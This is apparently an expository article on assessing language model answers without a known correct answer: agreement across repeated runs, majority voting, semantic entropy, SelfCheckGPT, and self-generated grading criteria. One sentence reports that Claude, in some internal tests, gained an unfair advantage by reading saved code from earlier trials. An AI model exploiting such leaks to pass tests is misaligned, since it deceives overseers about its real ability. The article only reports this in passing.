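# Assessing language model outputs without ground truth, by self-generated criteria and repeated runs

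## Judging an answer when no correct answer is known

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. People use such models to answer questions, draft documents and write software. A model can also work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database, and is then called an agent. This output can read well and still be wrong, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to assess it.

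The obvious way to judge a language model's output is to compare it with ground truth, meaning a correct answer or verdict that someone established independently of the model. Multiplication problems and programming exercises with tests have ground truth, but many of the requests people make of language models have no known correct answer.

Sometimes no correct answer is known because the task has more than one. Ten people could write ten different, good emails to the same landlord. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about customer support conversations. Research reports are harder still to judge, because experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive. The material behind a reference answer also keeps changing, so an answer key can become wrong within months.

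Other questions have a correct answer, but nobody at hand can supply it. For example, a small clinic may have no specialist in the disease a patient asks about. Anthropic treats expert review as the gold standard for grading, but notes that it is expensive, slow and often requires many experts.

Answers are harder still to judge in live use, because nobody has checked a model's reply when a customer reads it, and the evidence may arrive only as a complaint. Some replies can be checked against records. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the airline's database will show whether the reservation exists. But the database won't show whether the agent's advice about which flight to take was sound.

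### Asking again, and writing the criteria first

Two methods of assessment need only a language model. One is to repeat the request and compare the results. Each complete, independent attempt is called a run. Suppose someone asks a model in ten fresh conversations what year the Suez Canal opened. Seven runs give 1869, two give 1859 and one gives 1871. Agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer, here 0.7. A majority vote returns the most common answer, here 1869, which is correct.

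Digging began in 1859, and a model that confused the two dates might answer 1859 in all ten runs. Agreement would then be 1.0 even though the answer was wrong. A wrong answer that a model gives in most or all of its runs is called a consistent error.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence when one run has access to another's work, and keeping runs independent takes some care. Anthropic found that in some internal tests Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved code history of earlier "trials" (Anthropic's term for runs).

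The other method suits output that no two runs would word alike. Suppose a tenant wants an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Before anyone looks at a draft, the model writes a list of what a good email must do:

- give the day the heating failed
- request a repair by a definite date
- include a phone number for arranging access
- stay under 150 words

A judge, which is a language model used to grade an output, then checks the draft and finds that it meets every requirement except the phone number. Each requirement is a criterion, which an output either meets or fails. The whole list is a rubric, which may weight some criteria more heavily than others. These criteria are self-generated because the model wrote them for this one problem, without a human-written rubric or a reference answer.

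Rubrics come from education, where they take several forms. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics used with language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and from atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no propositions. They argue that a single overall score hides the reasons behind it, and that this does the most harm when no program can verify the answer. The boiler list is atomic, so its passes and failures at least show the tenant what to fix.

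A judge who has only the list and the draft will pass the draft even if it says the heating failed on Tuesday when it failed on Monday, because it still names a day. The grades also will not reflect any requirement that the model left off the list.

### Why identical requests give different outputs

Repetition would be pointless if a model always returned the same text. It usually does not, and the main reason is sampling. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability spreads. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

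$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work this through for an imaginary customer-support agent choosing among four next moves. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and only the temperature changes from row to row (the percentages are rounded):

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
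|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, about six runs in ten would look up the order and two would escalate the case. The runs then diverge further, because the chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. In an agent, that token can also decide which tool runs and what information comes back. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent's runs can also differ because a webpage or database changed between them, in which case the agent was not given the same task each time.

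Outputs still differ between runs when the temperature is set to zero, even though the choice of token is no longer random. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary at temperature zero. He sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

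The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up sums. The last digits of each token's score therefore depend on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but it can swap the order of two tokens with almost the same score.

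He offered this account as an alternative to a more common one, in which parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives that more common explanation. He objected that a graphics processor repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. A later experiment supports He's account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran identical inputs through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, twice alone and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token never differed between the two solo passes. Batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were nearly tied.

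That is a rate of only 0.19%, but a single changed token can change all the text after it. In a separate test on grade-school math problems, 53.8% of generated texts differed somewhere depending on whether the problem was processed alone or in a batch. That figure is without the retraining that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty propose as a remedy.

The differences also affect the final answers, whatever their cause. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across the 12 setups, accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and under 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not. Both models were run in a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit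 arithmetic, the variation on those problems nearly disappeared.

Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by using routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of load. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts about Feynman this way, but the routines were slower. A test workload took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how rounding affects tools that read a model's internal activity.

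Customers of a commercial service may not be able to set the temperature. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting from their requests. Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the May 2026 release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). OpenAI has a similar restriction on at least one model, which accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*.

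This matters less than it seems for assessing answers by repetition, because temperature zero is a poor setting for that purpose. Greedy decoding picks the top token whether the model gives it a probability of 51% or 99%, so a near-guess and a firm answer can look equally stable. The 1,000 texts about Feynman would still have been identical if the birthplace had been wrong.

### From a signal to a decision

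Agreement is a number, and so is the share of criteria that an output meets. Either can serve as a confidence signal. To find out whether such a signal is any good, someone has to try it on problems where the correct answers are known. Suppose a model answers five questions ten times each, and a person then looks up the answers:

| Question | Agreement | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
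| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.5 | right |
| E | 0.3 | wrong |

A standard measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Three right answers (A, B and D) and two wrong ones (C and E) make six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A and B each outrank both C and E, while D outranks E but falls below C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A signal unrelated to correctness would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

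The same table shows how someone could use agreement for selective prediction, which means answering only when confidence is high enough and otherwise abstaining or passing the case to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases that still get an answer. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and accuracy is 60%. Requiring agreement of at least 0.5 drops E, which lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy to 75%. Requiring at least 0.7 leaves only A and B, which are both right, so coverage is 40% and accuracy is 100%.

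A signal can rank answers well without showing when to abstain. If a second model's agreement on the same five questions, over 100 runs each, is 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93, the order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the threshold of 0.7 that worked well for the first model now accepts every answer, including the wrong ones. A usable threshold has to come from cases with known answers, and those cases have to resemble the ones without.

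Acting on the signal may not fix the answer. On question C, a majority vote returns the wrong answer, and more runs would probably return it again. On E, low agreement correctly indicates an error but doesn't supply the right answer. If the model reconsiders every answer with agreement below 0.7, it might correct C and E, but it might also change D, which was right. The net effect depends on how often a second attempt corrects an error and how often it spoils a correct answer. A failed criterion can be more useful because it can identify exactly what to change. For example, the model can add the phone number missing from the tenant's email, though this helps only if the email needed one.

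People who work on these methods hold roughly three positions. Some treat agreement between runs as evidence of correctness because they think separate runs are more likely to converge on the right answer than on any particular wrong one. Others trust explicit criteria, which they think make grading more dependable by giving a judge specific things to check instead of relying on an overall impression. Skeptics argue that both methods need an outside check, because the same error in a model can affect every run and every criterion it writes.

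## The case for trusting answers that repeat

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. Runs that reason correctly therefore reach the same answer, while runs that make mistakes can reach different ones. If several runs agree, the most likely explanation is that they are right. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, a work of philosophy, applies this reasoning to witnesses who accuse the same man of a crime, since their agreement would be surprising if they were lying.

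Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and each run has a 20% chance of giving the right one and is otherwise equally likely to give any of the other 99. Two independent runs are then both right 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and give the same wrong answer about 0.65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 99). So when two runs agree, they are right about 86% of the time, compared with 20% for a single run.

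According to Olsson and Shogenji's *Can we trust our memories?* (2004), the philosopher C. I. Lewis held in 1946 that agreement between independent reports makes a conclusion more probable only if each report has some credibility of its own. If every run in the example picked one of the 100 answers at random, two matching answers would be right 1% of the time, the same as a single answer.

The case for trusting agreement also depends on the model's errors being spread across different answers. If half of the wrong runs give the same popular misconception, two runs will both give it 16% of the time, four times as often as they are both right. An answer that two runs share is then right only about 20% of the time, the same as an answer from a single run.

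### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a method for answering questions. Their hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer (chain-of-thought prompting).
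2. Sample many runs instead of using greedy decoding. The main experiments used 40.
3. Ignore the reasoning, take the final answer from each run, and return the most common one.

If the $m$ runs end in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if run $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

In one example, Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The model is asked how far he rides between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled run subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both sampled runs gave the correct answer, 25.

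Wang and colleagues compared voting with greedy decoding on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Some of this gain might have come from having 40 attempts to choose from. To check, Wang and colleagues took the same number of runs from GPT-3 and returned the answer from the run that the model gave the highest probability. That helped much less than voting. They also found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that an answer is uncertain.

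These models are long out of date, and the size of the gains is now only of historical interest. But the method is still in use. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (November 2026) uses the majority vote as the baseline that newer methods have to improve on.

Later researchers have tried giving some runs more weight than others. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes one such method, CISC, which weights each run by the model's own stated or estimated confidence in it. CISC matched or beat plain majority voting with fewer runs. However, Althoubi (2026) tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* and found none more accurate than plain majority voting after statistical correction. Both results could be true if weighting mainly reduces the number of runs needed.

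### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run has a 0.6 chance of being right. A vote of five is right when at least three runs are right:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If each run has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the same sum gives 0.317, so the vote does worse than a single run. More runs push the two cases further apart. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give the probabilities for larger votes when each voter has a 0.6 chance, and the figures for 0.4 are their mirror image:

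| Runs | Vote is right if each run has a 0.6 chance | Vote is right if each run has a 0.4 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The case for trusting answers that repeat rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, the majority vote of a group of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes more reliable as the group grows.

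The size of the lead also matters. If each run is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1 - p$, and one answer leads the other by $d$ votes, then the leading answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^d}$$

according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). With $p = 0.6$ and five runs, a 3–2 result is right 60% of the time, a 4–1 result 77% and a 5–0 result 88%. A split vote is thus no better than one run, while a unanimous one is much better, and a system can stop sampling early once the lead is large enough. But if $p$ is 0.4, a unanimous answer is right only 12% of the time. Nobody knows $p$ for a question whose answer is unknown, so the vote count alone can't distinguish the two situations.

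With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. List and Goodin proved that for the right option to win, it is enough that each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. They give the example of a right answer with a 40% chance against two wrong ones with 30% each. As the number of votes grows, the shares settle near 40%, 30% and 30%, so the right answer wins.

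It may take a long time to win, though. With five runs, and ties broken at random, the right answer wins only 44.7% of the time, hardly better than the 40% of a single run. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for any number of runs. If there are $A$ possible answers, and the most probable one leads its nearest rival by a margin of $\gamma$ in probability, then a vote of $K$ independent runs returns the most probable answer with probability at least

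$$1 - (A - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

In the 40/30/30 case the margin is 0.1, and the formula requires 738 runs to guarantee a 95% chance. If the split were 60/20/20, the margin would be 0.4 and 47 runs would be enough. The formula is conservative, so fewer runs will often be enough, but it shows how quickly the number of runs needed grows as the margin shrinks.

How well voting across repeated runs works depends on how much the wrong answers agree, as well as on the model's accuracy in single runs. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) illustrates this with 20 responses to one question, eight of them correct. If the 12 wrong responses all agree, a vote among nine responses drawn at random from the 20 is right 20.5% of the time. If the wrong responses all differ, the vote is right 97.8% of the time.

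### Where voting stops helping

The same reasoning gives a limit on voting. For a question $x$, let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that one run gives answer $a$. By the law of large numbers, the share of runs that give each answer approaches this probability as the runs accumulate. Barring exact ties, the vote therefore settles on the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Over a set of questions, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct.

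Four invented questions show what this does to accuracy:

| Question | Chance that one run is right | What the wrong runs answer | Result of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | all the same | right |
| 2 | 0.7 | all the same | right |
| 3 | 0.4 | split evenly between two answers | right |
| 4 | 0.4 | all the same | wrong |

Single runs are right 60% of the time on average, while a vote across a very large number of runs is right on 75% of the questions. Most of the improvement comes from question 3, where voting raises accuracy from 40% to 100%. On question 4, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to zero because 60% of the runs give the same wrong answer.

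Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They contrast it with the share of problems on which at least one run is right, which keeps growing as runs are added. That growth helps someone who can recognize a right answer, for example by running a program's tests, but not someone who can only count votes. They conclude that a vote has generally settled within a few dozen runs, and that further runs add cost without improving the answer.

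### When answers are free text

Counting votes requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two correct paragraphs may have almost no sentences in common. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they noted that it could be extended to open-ended text with a good test of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

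*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies such a test to single sentences. A model writes a passage, then writes 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. For each sentence in the first passage, a judge answers whether each of the other 20 passages supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unusable reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence that only 3 of the 20 passages support would score 0.85, which suggests that the model made it up.

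Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to compare the passages. They measured how similar the sentences were, asked a question-answering system about each passage, calculated how rare each word was across the passages, and used a small classifier trained to detect contradictions. The judge worked best, and the contradiction classifier came close with less computation.

For the experiment, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote 238 passages, mostly about people with Wikipedia articles. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues then measured how well each score ranked the sentences, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is larger when a score catches more of the target sentences and flags fewer others. The maximum is 100, and a random ranking gets roughly the percentage of sentences that are targets.

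| Sentences to find | Random ranking | Best score from GPT-3's token probabilities | Judge with 20 repeated passages | Judge with Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with any error | 73.0 | 87.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Those with no error | 27.0 | 54.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Wholly invented ones, in passages that are partly sound | 29.7 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 65.3 |

Repetition beat the model's own token probabilities on every task. It also nearly matched checking against the Wikipedia text at finding sentences with any error, but that was the easiest task because most sentences had one. Checking against Wikipedia was clearly better at picking out fabrications in partly accurate passages, which is closer to what a reader of a mostly reliable model needs. Using 4 repeated passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation between the scores and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

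### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how much whole answers differ in meaning. It starts from entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as the probabilities become more even. But a model can spread its probability over several wordings of one answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but falls to 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged.

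Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts either one must accept the other. "It opened in November 1869" entails "It opened in 1869", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go into separate groups. The software compares answers together with the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own.

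Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognize entailment. Its groupings matched human labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

If $p_c$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Commercial services do not always reveal a model's probabilities, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also used a discrete version, in which $p_c$ is the share of runs in the group. This version performed about as well as the one that uses the model's probabilities.

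The ten answers about the Suez Canal in the previous section formed groups of 7, 2 and 1. Their discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$$

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0 nats, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Unlike agreement, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the three minority runs had all given different years, agreement would still be 0.7, but entropy would rise to 0.94.

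Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT-30B, an open model from 2022, with ten answers per question. The AUROC was 0.83 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied text. Among the ten answers to a TriviaQA question, they counted an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. This is direct evidence that wrong answers differ from one another, at least for that model on those questions. On CoQA the gap was smaller, 1.77 against 1.27.

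Temperature also mattered. Low temperatures made the answers more accurate but too similar to reveal much uncertainty, while high temperatures made them varied but less accurate. AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, with five sets of questions and six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The average was 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, even with solved examples in the prompt. The researchers removed the supporting texts that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had those texts.

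Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The researchers did not expect semantic entropy to catch consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data. Since the test also counted those errors, they regarded the AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

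Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies can differ just because they cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split these into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

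Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors. A model was asked when a British broadcaster's digital service began, and some of its answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and so reported uncertainty, although the difference did not matter.

More recent detectors use repetition as one signal among several. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, including how stable an answer is when someone rephrases the question. On its own benchmark it reached an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. Semantic entropy did much worse there than in the 2024 study, so its original results may not carry over to other models and questions. Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false output, includes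 it.

### One model, many runs

One objection is that these runs are not independent, because they all come from one model with the same training data and the same gaps. A similar objection applies to Condorcet's theorem when the voters are people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), jurors who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and methods, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

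Proponents can reply that runs of one question are independent draws, because once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, each run is generated without access to the others. Bay and Yearick looked for dependence between runs of the same problem in published records and found almost none. Runs look correlated across a whole test, but only because most of them succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones.

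That correlation matters to someone who wants to measure a model's average accuracy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same problem, measured across the test, then $n$ runs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, even a thousand repeats of a problem are worth fewer than ten independent attempts, so new questions would be more informative. But this does not prevent a vote on a single question from converging.

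Independence still does not make the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between independence and competence. Jurors' votes are independent only given everything the jurors share, including the evidence. In trials where that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Question 4 in the table above is the equivalent case for a language model, because its runs are perfectly independent and still converge on the wrong answer.

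Proponents therefore also recommend varying what the runs share, most simply the prompt. When Wang and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B with 40 different sets of worked examples instead of one, the vote's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 75.4%. Shuffling the order of the examples gave 73.8%. These small differences suggest that few of the vote's errors came from the particular examples in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a different test, rewording the question itself as a form of cross-examination.

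Wang and colleagues also tried combining two models, but a vote between PaLM-540B and the weaker LaMDA-137B scored only 36.9%. Each model gave a single greedy answer, so any disagreement was a tie. The score is almost exactly the average of the two models' separate scores, as expected if ties are broken at random. The result is therefore little help in judging whether agreement between models is good evidence.

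A second model can also help without a vote. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes giving it the first model's answer and measuring how low a probability it assigns to the words. This needs no repeated runs and might expose an error that one model makes every time. It would fail where both models have learned the same error, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that confident errors recur across providers.

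## The case for self-generated criteria

Counting how often answers agree, even in meaning rather than wording, helps little when good answers differ in substance. If a model writes ten emails to a customer about a late delivery, one might offer a refund and another a new delivery slot, and both could be good. All ten might also leave out the new delivery date, which counting agreement wouldn't reveal. Criteria avoid both problems because the judge compares each email with a list of requirements instead of with the other emails.

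The main argument for criteria is that small questions are easier to answer than large ones. "Is this a good email?" leaves the judge to decide what "good" means, and two judges may decide differently. "Does the email give the new delivery date?" leaves much less room for disagreement. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, found some evidence for this in human ratings. When annotators read logs of agents at work and rated each agent's overall progress, their ratings were only moderately consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. On individual criteria, alpha was 1.00, though only 12 criteria had two ratings.

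A list of verdicts also shows where a score came from. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, three runs of the same sales-analysis task all failed the official test. Checked against nine criteria, the runs met three, five and all nine, so the first agent had barely started while the third had nearly finished. However, the third run also shows that a log can satisfy every criterion even when the official test rejects the file the run produced.

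Anyone who doubts a verdict can check it against the output, and some verdicts need checking. For 218 criteria that the judge had marked as met, Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to "not met" in 73.5% of cases, abstained in a few more, and still marked the criterion as met in about a fifth.

People can also write criteria, but slowly. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench test. A model can write a new list for every request, including requests that nobody anticipated.

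### From a task to a score

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Read the task and note what it asks for.
2. Sketch what a strong answer would need, including anything the task leaves unstated.
3. Turn the sketch into a handful of yes-or-no criteria, with weights, before seeing any answer.
4. Check the answer against each criterion.
5. Combine the verdicts into the weighted share of criteria met.

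Suppose a furniture shop has to tell a customer that a table due on June 3 will arrive on June 9. The customer needs the new date, may be annoyed, and may not be home that day. The model writes four criteria from this description and then receives a draft: "I'm sorry, but your table will not arrive on June 3 as we promised. We will deliver it on June 9. Thank you for your patience."

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
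|---|---|---|
| Gives June 9 as the new delivery date | 3 | met |
| Apologizes for the delay | 2 | met |
| Explains how to choose another date | 2 | not met |
| Stays under 120 words | 1 | met |

If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The draft scores (3 + 2 + 0 + 1)/8 = 6/8 = 0.75.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements published checklist methods, includes this formula and a simpler one that weights every criterion equally. With equal weights, a draft that failed any one of the four criteria would score 0.75. With the weights above, a draft that omitted the date would score 0.625, and one that was too long would score 0.875.

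Even 0.625 seems too high for an email that fails at its main purpose, so Qin and colleagues also report whether an output failed any criterion. They let the judge abstain when the log has too little evidence to assess a criterion, and leave those criteria out of the calculation so that missing evidence does not count as failure.

Writing the list of criteria before reading a draft prevents the draft from influencing the list. Someone who had just read the draft might add "thanks the customer for their patience" and never think to add a criterion about rebooking. Graders can also apply a list written in advance to any number of drafts, which makes the scores comparable.

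### Branch-Solve-Merge and TICK

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this procedure, which chooses between two answers. A model first reads only the question and writes up to five criteria, each with a short note on how to judge it. It then scores both answers from 1 to 5 on each criterion, using a separate call for each one, and software adds up the scores. The grading runs twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result is a tie unless both runs choose the same answer.

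The instruction to generate criteria is the same for every subject, but the criteria vary. The model often chose clarity, relevance and creativity for writing questions, and correctness and efficiency for coding questions.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions for which people have compared pairs of answers. These are the results for writing questions, with LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, as the judge:

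| How the judge decided | Verdict matched a person's | Verdict changed with the order of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict on the pair | 43% | 52% |
| One overall score for each answer | 45% | 30% |
| Criteria, all graded in one call | 43% | 43% |
| Majority vote of repeated verdicts | 52% | 36% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 55% | 17% |

Listing criteria did not help when the model then graded all of them in one call. Branch-Solve-Merge did better than a majority vote with as many verdicts as it had criteria, so its advantage came from asking different questions, not just from asking more often. Its verdicts matched people's only 3 percentage points more often, but the order of the answers affected them much less. The judge also favored long answers less. When people preferred the shorter answer, its verdict differed from theirs 39% of the time instead of 55%.

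Stronger judges gained less. With GPT-4, agreement with human verdicts rose from 59% to 62%, and the effect of order hardly changed. On pairs that included one of GPT-4's own answers, agreement rose from 51% to 54%.

Criteria also did little for reasoning questions unless the judge had a solution to compare with. With a solution written by GPT-4, LLaMA-2-70B-chat's agreement with people rose from 47% to 57%. Without one, on a sample of 100, it rose only from 46% to 48%. A judge that cannot solve a problem may be unable to check an answer's logic, even when its criteria call for that.

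TICK, which Jonathan Cook and colleagues introduced in October 2024, is simpler. A model turns the instruction into yes-or-no questions, a judge answers them about the output, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. The original prompt asked for two to eight questions, according to Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*

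Zhou and Tan reran TICK with newer models. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions, and GPT-5 answered them for 100 pairs of responses, each with a known preference. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and tied in 15. Some ties are inevitable with short lists, because five equally weighted criteria allow only six scores. The experiment did not include a judge working without criteria, so it shows that the scores usually match the preferences but not how much the criteria contributed.

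Furuhashi and colleagues did make that comparison. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six different ways, one of them based on TICK's prompt, and eight models served as judges. On 885 pairs of answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When the judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, checklists helped less consistently. No single way of writing them was best for every judge and task. The evidence for criteria is therefore stronger for choosing between answers than for rating one alone.

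### Specific criteria and generic ones

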